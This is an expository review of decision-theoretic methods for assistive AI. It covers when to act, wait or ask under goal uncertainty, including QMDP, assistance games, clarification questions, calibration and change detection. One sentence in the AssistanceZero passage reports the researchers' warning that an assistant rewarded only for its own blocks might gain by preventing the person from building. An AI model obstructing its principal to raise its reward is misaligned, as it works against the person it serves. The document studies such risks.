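In a stopping problem, QMDP never finishes earlier than the best rule, because it values finishing correctly and never undervalues watching. One-step look-ahead has the opposite bias and can only stop too early. The best rule's limit therefore lies between theirs, but that range is wide here, since one-step look-ahead finishes at net evidence of 1 and QMDP at 7. A designer can narrow the gap by combining the two methods. If the assistant works through the next three moves in full and applies QMDP only to the beliefs it could hold after them, its limit falls to 5 and its total cost to 17.1.

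An assistant that uses QMDP also never accepts an extra penalty to gain information. Suppose it could scan the person's older folders and learn the goal for certain, for a total penalty of 4. Scanning before the first move and then finishing would bring a total penalty of 4 instead of 16.5. But QMDP gives the no-op a score of −1 and the scan a score of −4, because it assumes that the assistant will know the goal after either of them. So the assistant never runs the scan and keeps watching until the net evidence reaches 7. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) explains that such methods assign no value to gathering information, and *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls the assumption crude for the same reason.

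Some interfaces act mainly to gather information. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) describes one called BIGPoint, which helps people move a cursor to a target. The person signals left or right, occasionally by mistake, and the assistant chooses how far the cursor jumps. After each signal, it updates its belief about the target and picks the jump that should reduce its uncertainty most. If the targets are equally likely and the person makes no mistakes, the best jump is to the middle of the remaining targets, because the next signal will rule out half of them.

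QMDP is still a sensible choice in some settings. Its assumption is correct if one observation reveals the goal. Fern and colleagues argue that people's actions often reveal their goals quickly, even if the assistant does nothing, so the assistant has little need to gather information deliberately. They tested this in three experiments.

### Doors, recipes and folders

The first experiment used a simple computer game. A person moved around a grid of 49 squares to collect wood, food or gold and had to open a door to enter each new square. After each action, the assistant could open one of the four doors around the person or do nothing. Twelve computer science students each played one session.

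Fern and colleagues tested two versions of the assistant. One used QMDP with a fixed model of how people move. The other updated its model of the person after every trial and used rollouts, in which the assistant simulates one helpful action and then lets the modelled person complete the task alone. With rollouts, people needed 339 actions instead of the 750 they would have needed without help, a saving of about 55 per cent. QMDP saved about 51 per cent. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. Even that assistant couldn't have saved every action, because the person always opened the first door.

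Fern and colleagues calculated the shortest route without help and measured the savings against it. The students did not play without the assistant. Some of them took longer routes than necessary, so the real savings were probably larger.

The assistant never chose the no-op in this game. Opening a wrong door left the person no worse off than opening none, so doing nothing had no advantage. The experiment therefore measured how well the assistant inferred goals, but not whether it would hold back when it should.

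The kitchen experiment came closer to a test of timing. Twelve students prepared dishes from eight recipes by fetching ingredients, pouring them into a bowl, mixing and heating them. The assistant could take several actions in a row, then hand the turn back to the person with a no-op. People could not just ignore what it did. If it opened the wrong cupboard, the right one had to stay shut, because only one could be open at a time. Fern and colleagues barred the assistant from pouring ingredients because nobody could undo a pour.

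QMDP reduced the number of actions people took by 54 per cent and rollouts by 64 per cent, although the results varied widely. QMDP tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others, while rollouts acted sooner, as one would expect from the file example. QMDP overvalues waiting because it assumes that the assistant will soon know the goal, whereas rollouts undervalue it because they assume that the person will get no further help. In the kitchen, where a wrong action usually did little damage, the bias towards acting seems to have worked better.

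Fern and colleagues also simulated users in both games to see whether deeper planning would help. In the door game, looking three steps ahead raised the saving from 54 to 62 per cent but increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen game, deeper planning made no significant difference. The planner had an unusually good model in these tests, because it could sample from the policy that generated the simulated user's actions.

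The third experiment used records of 810 requests, made during real work, to open or save a file in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant recommended three folders and took the user straight to the first one. With an existing program that made one set of recommendations per request, users needed an average of 1.37 clicks to reach the right folder, compared with about 2.6 with the standard Windows dialogue. The new assistant revised its recommendations whenever the user ignored them and clicked elsewhere, and considered folders that the user had never opened. Together these changes reduced the average to 1.23 clicks. Revising the recommendations reduced the average by only 0.03 clicks when the assistant considered a restricted set of folders, but by 0.08 when it considered all of them. The users in this comparison were simulated and accepted every recommendation that shortened their path.

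### When a belief threshold is enough

A full plan for a hidden-goal MDP can be enormous, but sometimes the best policy is a threshold on the belief. This is true if the hidden part has two possible values, such as "needs help" and "doesn't need help", and the assistant can intervene only once, which ends the problem. By the same straight-line argument as in the file example, the beliefs at which it is best to intervene form a single interval. If intervening is right when the assistant is certain that help is needed, the interval runs from some threshold up to 1. The file example has two thresholds because it has two ways to finish.

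With three or more possible hidden values, a belief is no longer a single number. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives conditions under which a curve replaces the threshold, with stopping best on one side and continuing best on the other. Without such conditions, the stopping and continuing regions can have any shape, according to *Multiple Stopping Time POMDPs* (2017). In a hidden-goal MDP where the world changes, the evidence that justifies an action may also depend on the world's current state.

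Assistants can often intervene several times but not without limit, perhaps because people tolerate only a few interruptions. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, studied this problem for the defender of a computer network. The defender has L defensive actions, such as cancelling users' certificates or blocking all incoming traffic, and each of them disrupts normal service. At every step there is a small chance that an intrusion begins, and it then continues until the defender has used all L actions. The defender can't see the intrusion directly, only the numbers of security alerts and login attempts.

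Hammar proved that the best policy has one threshold for each number of actions left. If α₁ is the threshold for the last action, α₂ the threshold when two are left, and so on, then

α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ α_L

The defender should therefore demand at least as much evidence for the last action as for any earlier one. The proof assumes that alerts can be ordered so that higher ones are always stronger evidence of an intrusion. It then shows, step by step through the calculation of the Bellman equation, that each additional action in reserve is worth no more than the one before, so going from one action to none gives up at least as much as going from three to two.

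Suppose an assistant looks after two folders, one after the other, and can warn the person about each. A warning gains 100 points if the person needs it and loses 100 if they don't. When the assistant decides about a folder, its belief that a warning is needed will be either 2/3 or 16/17, with equal probability. A warning is then worth 33.3 or 88.2 points on average. An assistant with two warnings should use both, whichever beliefs it has. An assistant with only one should use it on the first folder if its belief is 16/17, but save it if its belief is 2/3, because a warning saved for the second folder is worth 60.8 on average. The chess assistant of Narayanan and colleagues, which can override a player only a few times, has to make the same kind of comparison.

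Threshold theorems also make good policies much easier to find. In simulations with three defensive actions, Hammar compared a search over just the three thresholds with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and with a general method for solving POMDPs. The threshold search and PPO both came close to the best policy within an hour, though the threshold search was clearly faster. The general method had not converged by the end of the test. The three thresholds also did better than a standard detection rule with a single threshold of 0.75.

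### When the principal responds to the assistant

The hidden-goal MDP treats the principal's policy as fixed, but people change their behaviour in response to what an assistant does. They may repeat a gesture that the assistant understood, or stop doing a task that it usually completes. An assistance game accounts for this by modelling the principal and the assistant as two players who share a reward function, which only the principal knows at first.

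The person's policy and the assistant's policy then depend on each other. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that an assistant's inference from an action depends on the person's whole policy, because that policy determines the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. If people deliberately choose moves that make sense for only one goal, a single move can reveal the goal, and QMDP's assumption is then correct. The same move may reveal very little if they act as though nobody were watching.

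Most methods for solving assistance games avoid this circularity by fixing a model of the person first. The game then becomes a POMDP for the assistant alone. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an assistant that helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier studies had considered fewer than 20 goals. At each step the assistant can place a block, break one, move or do nothing. A correct change to the building earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1.

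An assistant first trained with PPO learned to do almost nothing. It built 0 per cent of the house on average, and 7 per cent after several improvements to the training. The rewards help explain why. A correct block earns as much as an incorrect one loses, so the static threshold for placing a block is a probability of 1/2. An untrained assistant can't predict the house, so nearly every block it tries is wrong, and early in training it mainly learns that acting loses reward. Once it has stopped acting, it has little chance to discover that it could act well with better predictions.

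One attempted improvement was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the plan of the house and the person's next action, then chooses its own actions with a search procedure that uses these predictions to compare possible sequences. In the same test, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. The researchers then trained it with a more realistic model of people, which combined imitation of five human players with planning. It built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built 3 per cent.

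Real players built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human.

A single threshold would not suit such a task, because some actions require more knowledge of the plan than others. The assistant could dig out the foundation as soon as the player had marked the outline, but it would need to know much more to add decorations. It also treated corrections as evidence about the plan. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

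Gori and colleagues explain the drawback of fixing a model of the person. If people change their behaviour in response to the assistant, the POMDP that it has solved no longer describes the situation. An assistant that learns by trial and error then has to learn from behaviour that keeps changing. It may also attribute to its own actions results that the person achieved by working around its mistakes. Gori and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a partially observable stochastic game, in which the person and the assistant each have their own observations, actions and rewards. Such games are in general too hard to solve, so designers still have to simplify them, for example by assuming that they know one of the two policies. But starting from the full game lets designers see which features of the interaction they have left out. The paper illustrates the approach with simulated users,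 so it offers no evidence that the resulting assistants serve people better.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let both sides learn. In each of T rounds, the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Over time, the person's actions become a kind of code for what they want. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies that someone could have chosen with hindsight, and the regret is

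(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward achieved)

where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4). Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and the two sides eventually earn at least 63 per cent of what the best pair would have earned. If they agree on a code beforehand, the regret grows only with about the square root of T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in general, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP.

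The 63 per cent figure comes from diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is a list of responses, one for each action the person might take, and the person uses whichever entry serves them best. Each new entry adds less when the list already contains good alternatives. Efficient methods for problems with this property can guarantee at least 63 per cent of the optimum. The person's algorithm also needs to change its policy more slowly than the assistant's, so that the assistant's algorithm has time to adapt.

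The result has two limits when applied to the timing of help. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which few people would do. The assistant also responds after every action, so it never has to decide whether to wait for another. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave to future work long interactions in which the person's preference stays fixed, as in the file-sorting example.

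## Helping before the goal is known, and asking instead of watching

Under the stopping rules in the earlier sections, the assistant works out the principal's goal before acting on it, which roboticists call "predict, then act". This suits the file example, where the assistant can't both remove the originals and keep them. But many tasks begin with steps that serve several goals, and the assistant can help with those before it knows which goal is right. For example, someone reaching across a table for either of two cups side by side starts with almost the same movement. An unsure assistant can also ask, which may be better than watching until it is confident.

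### Moving towards several goals at once

In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a program adds movements of its own. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, objected that a program that must predict the goal before helping may not become confident until the person has nearly reached it. Their program updates its belief about the goal after every joystick movement, but doesn't wait for that belief to pass a threshold before acting. It makes the movement with the lowest expected remaining cost, assuming it will know the goal from then on. This is hindsight optimisation, which here amounts to the QMDP shortcut of the previous section.

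Suppose the two cups are equally likely and lie 20 degrees to either side of straight ahead. Moving the arm 1 centimetre straight ahead brings it about 0.94 centimetres closer to both. A program that knew the goal would bring the arm 1 centimetre closer to the right cup, and one that waited for 80 per cent confidence would gain nothing. The directions to the cups diverge as the arm approaches, so the same movement gains half a centimetre once each cup is 60 degrees off the arm's path, and nothing once the arm is level with the cups. By then, the person's steering has probably shown which cup they want.

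QMDP waited too long in the file example, where finishing the job ended the chance to learn. Here the joystick signals keep coming while the arm moves, so the program can help and watch at the same time.

Javdani and colleagues tested hindsight optimisation with people. In a grasping task, participants were faster and used less joystick input than with a predict-then-act method, which predicted one goal and blended in help for it. Their ratings were mixed, because some people disliked giving up control for speed. In a feeding task, where people used the robot arm to pick up a bite of food, the predict-then-act method took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold and helped only 31 per cent of the time. In a third study, where a person and a robot shared a gift-wrapping task, hindsight optimisation reduced people's idle time and the number of collisions with the robot.

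Programs can now predict goals better than they did in these older studies. The predictor in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) correctly identified the target of a cursor movement in 74.6 per cent of cases after a quarter of the path and in 91.2 per cent after half. Even so, an assistant that waited for 90 per cent confidence would probably not help until almost halfway through a typical movement.

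### Later work on helping under uncertainty

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to a simulated household robot. The robot keeps 20 guesses about the person's goal and the steps towards it. It scores each possible step by multiplying the chance that the person will need it by the time the robot would save them, then subtracting the robot's own effort and any unnecessary disturbance to the home. If someone has picked up two forks but might be setting either of two tables, the robot hands them two plates and lets them choose the table. It also returns objects that turn out to be unnecessary. The robot saved more time than assistants that committed to the most probable goal, and the ranking was the same in a small trial with ten human players.

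Farhadi and colleagues also used the whole belief over goals, but to decide how much control the assistant should take. In their analysis, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the level of assistance. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the best level is 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. Choosing either of those levels is right half the time and off by 0.6 the other half, so the average squared error is 0.18. Choosing 0.5 is always off by 0.3, which halves the squared error to 0.09. If both goals need the same level, using the whole belief does not help.

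In a cursor study with 12 people, the assisting program's share of control rose from an average of 0.28 to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. People reached the target in 98.3 per cent of trials, compared with 72.1 per cent without help and 92.5 per cent with a program that intervened only when it judged its own action better than theirs. The study did not compare the program with hindsight optimisation.

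Confidence thresholds are still in use. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose new goals as a task unfolds. Their robot leaves the person in full control until its confidence in one goal exceeds 0.8, and then contributes only a tenth of the movement. Twelve people spent less time steering with the robot's help than without it, although the tasks took about as long overall. Eleven of them preferred this system. Participants complained that another system, which takes over once it has settled on a goal, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The systems differed in several other ways, so the study doesn't show how much the threshold or the robot's small share of the movement contributed to these results.

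Other researchers have dropped goal inference. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that learns to increase the influence of a person's actions on their surroundings. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. The assistant learns to complete predictable text until the likelihood of the whole completion falls below a threshold, leaving the design decisions to the programmer. But in Puig and colleagues' household, an assistant that ignored what people did and took the step most common across randomly drawn goals saved them little time.

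### When no step serves every goal

An assistant can't give goal-neutral help when every step that helps with one goal does nothing for the others or hinders them. For example, if two cups are in opposite directions, no movement brings the arm closer to both. In other tasks, some steps help with every goal at first, but these run out, as they do once the arm is level with the cups.

No finish in the file example serves both goals, but both may need the same preparation. Suppose the assistant must check that every copy is complete before either finish, and that this takes as long as four moves. If it decides first and checks afterwards, the expected cost at a delay cost of 1 is 16.5 + 4 = 20.5. If it checks while it watches, the expected cost stays at 16.5, because the best rule never stops before the fourth move. Like the reversible first steps discussed earlier, the check uses the waiting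 time, but it does not tell the assistant which finish to choose.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the assistant can ask whether the person wants the originals, and the answer is always true. If it asks, it will finish correctly, so its only cost is that of the question, including the interruption and any delay before the answer. Asking at the start is worthwhile if this cost is below the expected cost of the best watching policy, which is 16.5 at a delay cost of 1 per move and 38.0 at a delay cost of 5.

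A higher delay cost makes a quick answer more valuable, but it also makes waiting for a slow one worse. Suppose the interruption has a cost of 10 and the assistant waits six moves for the answer. At a delay cost of 1 per move, the total is 16, and asking is barely worthwhile. At a delay cost of 5, the total is 40, and watching is better.

A question is worth less if the assistant can ask it only after watching for a while, perhaps because the person was on the phone. The table gives the highest price at which asking is still worthwhile, assuming a delay cost of 1 and that the assistant can also postpone the question.

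| Net evidence, either way | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 4.6 |

Since asking is most useful when the goals are equally likely, an assistant that can ask from the start should either ask before the first move or not ask at all. This depends on the symmetry of the example. If the person's likely goal were clear at first and became doubtful later, the best time to ask could also be later.

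### Asking only if the answer would improve the result

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that asks a question only when it expects the answer to improve the result enough to justify asking. A more common rule for language-model assistants is to keep asking until uncertainty about the user's intent falls below a threshold, but an answer can reduce that uncertainty without changing what the assistant should do.

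In their question-answering tests, a language model lists five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as the belief. REVOIR drafts a reply and estimates its quality under each meaning. It also drafts five questions, simulates how a user with each meaning would answer them, and estimates how good its reply would be after each answer. Then

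value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question − cost of the answer

REVOIR asks the best question if the value of asking it, minus a penalty for message length, exceeds the value of acting now. The penalty is zero up to a word budget, then rises steadily to 1, the value of a perfect reply, at twice the budget.

The model assumes that the user opens with a request, has a fixed intent and responds to every question. It gives the assistant no option to watch, which makes sense in a chat where nothing new arrives until the assistant says something. In the file example, an assistant using this model would compare asking only with finishing immediately, which has an expected loss of 50. It would therefore accept a loss of up to 50 to get an answer, although watching would mean a loss of only 16.5.

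REVOIR also considers whether the user could correct a wrong reply. Suppose a correction in the file example costs 10 and fully repairs a wrong finish. Finishing at random and waiting for a correction then costs 5 on average, so a question is worth asking only if it costs less than 5.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. The table gives results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. A perfect reply scores 1. The results for the first two methods are at their largest word budgets.

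| Method | Questions, reply final | Score | Questions and corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Ask to reduce uncertainty, less costs | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

When users could correct its replies, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, except with its smallest budget, where its questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0 but corrections brought the total to 2.2. When the reply was final, a majority vote among 20 attempts scored higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but used more than three times as much text.

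Another result shows that goal-neutral help can compete with asking. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before replying and asked no questions, it scored higher than every method that asked questions. It tended to cover several meanings at once, so when asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring did not penalise length, so the result may overstate how much people would like such replies.

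The second test, ADAPT, used simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8 per cent of preferences for users in those examples and 56.0 per cent for new users. An assistant trained to ask useful questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

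REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful together but not separately, much as one-step look-ahead did in the file example. The simulated users are also a weakness, because they might correct the assistant more often than real users would. Nine people who reviewed conversations from the first test agreed with the simulated user's verdicts in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections.

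### Searching first and working while waiting

The answer to a question may already be in the principal's records. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, an agent can search for a missing requirement, ask a person, or do parts of the task that don't depend on it. The requirement is in the records with probability p, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next one succeeds:

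q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The number of failures therefore plays the same role as net evidence in the file example. In each period, the person is available with probability a and can answer one question. The model assigns a penalty of w to each period of delay, c to each search, κ to each question for the interruption, and η to each answer for the person's time. It assumes the agent knows all these numbers.

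If the agent has no other work, its best policy is to search until a set number of failures and then ask. After asking, it should keep searching while the person is unavailable as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

If a search succeeds, the agent withdraws the question, which saves the person's time and an average wait of 1/a periods. The left-hand side is the chance of success multiplied by this saving.

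For example, suppose w = η = 1, a = α = 0.5, c = 0.1 and p = 0.6. The first search succeeds with probability 0.30. After four failures, the next search succeeds with probability 0.043, and an agent that has already asked should still try it. After five failures the probability is 0.022, and that agent should stop searching. When an agent should first ask depends on κ, the penalty for interrupting. It should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failure if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60.

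An agent should sometimes ask sooner if it has other work to do. Suppose a single search would settle whether the records contain the requirement, the chance that they do is 0.5, κ is 1 and the other costs are unchanged. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, but one with one period of other work should ask immediately, because it can do that work while the person answers. Asking immediately raises the chance that the person has to answer, from 0.50 to 0.75.

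The option to withdraw a question similarly lowers the expected total cost for the agent with other work, from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the person again answers more often. A designer who minimised only the number of questions would reject both improvements.

### Burdensome, late and mistaken answers

Questions burden people. Both models include a penalty for this burden, but somebody has to set it, and it may change during the day. If one person supervises several agents, a question from one can also delay the others. When two agents can't continue until the person answers, answering one first delays the other by an average of 1/a periods. If the person is available half the time (a = 1/2) and the delay penalties are 4 and 1 per period, answering the more urgent question first adds a penalty of 2 for the other task.

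*When Should AI Agents Ask?* proposes a policy that adds up such costs for every pair of tasks. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07 per cent above the optimum, compared with 1.24 per cent for a policy that ignored how tasks delay one another. The proposed policy's average cost was also 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking.

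The paper also reports a test in which language-model agents chose suppliers and a scripted person answered their questions. When the person was available in only a quarter of periods and searching was expensive, the new policy cost 11.2 per cent less on average than the one that ignored interactions. Agents using the new policy asked 3.0 questions per group of four tasks instead of 4.0. The size of the saving is uncertain because there were only ten groups and the standard deviation was 27.2 percentage points, though the model's prediction was similar, at 9.4 per cent. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, the two policies cost the same.

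Late answers make a policy of always asking much worse. In the simulations, its cost was 6.3 per cent above the optimum when the person was always available, but 60.1 per cent above when the person was available a quarter of the time. A new policy that lets agents work and search while they wait reduces this loss, but the agents still need a good estimate of how often the person is available. When the estimate was too low by 0.2, the new policy's cost was up to 10.3 per cent above the optimum in individual cases.

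Neither model deals fully with wrong answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* assumes that every answer is correct. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran tests with an inattentive simulated user who answered a fifth of the questions unhelpfully, for example with "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR still scored highest on both Llama models they tested when its reply was final. However, an assistant can recognise an unhelpful answer more easily than a false one.

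In the file example, suppose the person misreads the question and gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Starting from even odds, the answer raises the assistant's belief in one goal to 90 per cent. With a delay cost of 1, the expected loss is then 10 if the assistant finishes immediately and 8.9 if it watches further before deciding. Asking at the outset is therefore worth at most 7.6, less than half the 16.5 that a reliable answer would be worth. The assistant should treat the answer as strong evidence and keep watching until at least one more move supports it.

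## When the assistant's model of the principal is wrong

The stopping rules so far assume that the assistant's model of its principal is correct. If the model is wrong, the assistant still acts when its belief reaches the threshold, but that belief no longer matches how often the assistant is right.

### Moves that carry less information than assumed

Suppose moves point to the true goal only 55 per cent of the time, but the assistant assumes two in three. The true likelihood ratio of a move is 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, instead of 2. At net evidence of 4, the true odds are only about 2.2 to 1, so the assistant is wrong in 31 per cent of cases, while its own estimate is 5.9 per cent. It also watches longer, for 15.2 moves on average. At a delay cost of 1, its total expected cost is 46.2, compared with 16.5 if its assumption were correct.

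An assistant that knew the true figure would act sooner, at net evidence of 2, because waiting for weak evidence is less worthwhile. Its total would be 44.1, so stopping at the wrong time adds only about 2. The false belief does more damage to other decisions, such as whether to ask the person. At net evidence of 4, the assistant thinks a reliable answer would save it 5.9, when it would really save 30.9, so it will often fail to ask.

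A wrong model does the most damage when the assistant can't undo its action. Suppose a wrong removal carries a loss of 1,000. If the assistant's model were right, the earlier rule of removing at 8 and keeping at −4 would wrongly remove files for 0.4 per cent of the people who want them kept. With the weaker moves, it does so for 12.2 per cent, and the expected loss is about 110, compared with 50 for keeping the originals at once. Underestimating how reliable the moves are does little harm. If moves are right 80 per cent of the time and the assistant assumes they are right two times in three, a limit of ±4 gives an expected loss of 7.0, compared with 6.4 for the best limit.

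Assistants can also be overconfident because they count the same evidence twice. For example, a program might record a dragged file once as the drag and again as the change to the folder. It then reaches a count of 4 when the true net evidence is 2, and is wrong 20 per cent of the time. A designer who noticed the errors could fix this by doubling the limit, even without finding the cause. Duplication is harder to fix when it is irregular, because no single limit suits both ten files dragged in one gesture and ten separate decisions.

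Shaikh simulated a milder version of this problem, in which each signal had a correlation of 0.6 with the one before but the belief update treated them as independent. With its threshold tuned for these signals, the method had a total cost of 0.158, compared with 0.153 for independent signals. A simpler rule that reacted to any single alarming signal had a total cost of 0.166. Tuning the threshold probably offset part of the double counting.

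### Calibration in a model that judges its own work

Shaikh's paper is mainly about a language model deciding when to hand a task to a stronger one. The model must estimate whether its own answer will be correct, and no one's goal is uncertain, but the decision has the same form as the assistant's.

A small model writes an answer in T steps. After each step it has a belief B that the finished answer will be correct, based on signals such as how unsure it was about its latest word. It can continue, at a cost of κ per step, or hand over to a larger model that is right with probability q, at a cost of γ. A wrong final answer costs L. At the last step, handing over has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L and answering has an expected cost of (1 − B)L, so the small model should hand over if

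B ≤ q − γ/L

With the values in Shaikh's simulation (q = 0.9, γ = 0.15 and L = 1), this threshold is 0.75. Before the last step, the small model can also wait for another signal and hand over later. Shaikh proves that the best rule still has one threshold at each step, but that this threshold can rise or fall over time. When each of the 40 steps carried a penalty of 0.002, the threshold rose gradually from 0.02 to 0.08 and then jumped to 0.75 at the end, because another signal was nearly always worth waiting for. With a penalty ten times as large, the threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, fell to about 0.20 and then rose again.

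These thresholds are only as good as the belief. Suppose the small model compares just two options, finishing alone and handing over now, and uses the threshold at which they are equally good. Shaikh shows that the average extra cost from using an estimated belief B̂ in place of the true belief B is then at most

L × E|B − B̂|

The estimate changes the decision only if it and the true belief are on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss from a wrong choice is then L times the true belief's distance from the threshold, which is smaller than the estimate's error. With a badly chosen threshold, however, even a tiny error can cause a large loss. For example, with a threshold of 0.5 at the last step of the simulation, a true belief of 0.49 and an estimate of 0.51 lead to different choices, and the wrong one causes a loss of 0.26.

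Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule. The bound alone can't establish this, because it gives only an upper limit on the extra cost from miscalibration. In the file example with 55 per cent moves, the belief at stopping was off by 25 percentage points and the extra cost was about 2. The simulations support the conclusion more directly. When 30 per cent of the failing answers produced the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent. The small model also handed over 37 per cent of tasks instead of 47, although it needed more help.

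Calibration is not enough either, because an assistant that always gave each goal in the file example a probability of 50 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). This score also penalises a forecaster for ignoring evidence.

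Shaikh registered three predictions before testing the method on 257 short programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter one. The test confirmed two of the predictions. Handing over partway reached about 75 per cent accuracy with 30 per cent fewer generated tokens than routing tasks after the small model had finished. The belief also became better at separating successes from failures as the answer grew, ranking a success above a failure 51 per cent of the time at the start, hardly better than chance, and 76 per cent by the end. The third prediction, that the method's advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse, has not been tested on real models.

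The test used one pair of models and one run. Its threshold was constant, so it provides no evidence about the changing thresholds in the theory. The token count weights both models' tokens equally, although the larger model's tokens cost more. Calibration was unusually easy because running each program showed whether it worked. But an assistant may never find out what its principal wanted, especially if people don't complain when it finishes a task wrongly.

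### A goal that changes

Suppose the person in the file example at first wants the originals removed, but decides to keep them when the net evidence has reached 3. The assistant is then one move away from removing them. Even if two in three moves now point to keeping them, the net evidence will reach 4 before −4 in 49.8 per cent of runs, because the earlier moves still count in full.

Statisticians call such problems quickest change detection. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) describe an observer watching a stream of observations whose statistical properties change at an unknown moment. The observer tries to detect the change quickly without raising too many false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of its standard deviation at observation 500. The change is invisible on a graph, but the detection method raises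 an alarm at about observation 1,000.

Albert Shiryaev's formulation of 1963 gives the moment of change, ν, a known probability distribution. If T is the moment of the alarm, the observer minimises

P(T < ν) + λ × E[delay after ν]

The first term is the probability of a false alarm, and λ is the penalty for each step of delay relative to a false alarm. In the test of a fixed goal, every move adds to the delay penalty and gives evidence about the same goal. Here, watching adds no penalty until the goal changes, and observations from before the change describe the old goal.

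As Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Shiryaev proved that if the change has the same chance ρ of happening at every step, the best rule is to raise the alarm when the probability p that it has already happened reaches a threshold. At each step, the observer first increases p to p + (1 − p)ρ, then uses Bayes' rule to update it with the new observation. A threshold of 94.1 per cent keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5.9 per cent.

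For example, suppose the person first asked for removal but has a 5 per cent chance of changing their mind before each move. Ten moves point to removal and the next four to keeping. An assistant that assumed a fixed goal would count a net six moves for removal and be 98.5 per cent confident that the person still wants it. With Shiryaev's update, the probability that the person now wants to keep the originals is 74 per cent. The ten earlier moves have little effect because the probability that the person has changed their mind settles at 5.3 per cent during that run and goes no lower.

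A designer who can't estimate ρ can use the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page devised for quality control. It keeps a score W, which starts at zero, and updates it after each observation:

new W = max(0, old W + log likelihood ratio of the new goal to the old)

In the file example, the CUSUM score W rises by 1 for each move that points to keeping and falls by 1 for each move that points to removal. It never drops below zero, so it discards any surplus of evidence for removal. The assistant raises the alarm when W reaches a limit. A plain count would keep the surplus, which would average 10 after 30 moves, and the assistant would then need about 42 more moves to reach net evidence of 4 for keeping.

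| Limit on W | Average moves before a false alarm | Average moves to detect a change, starting from W = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 78 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 171 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 360 | 15.0 |

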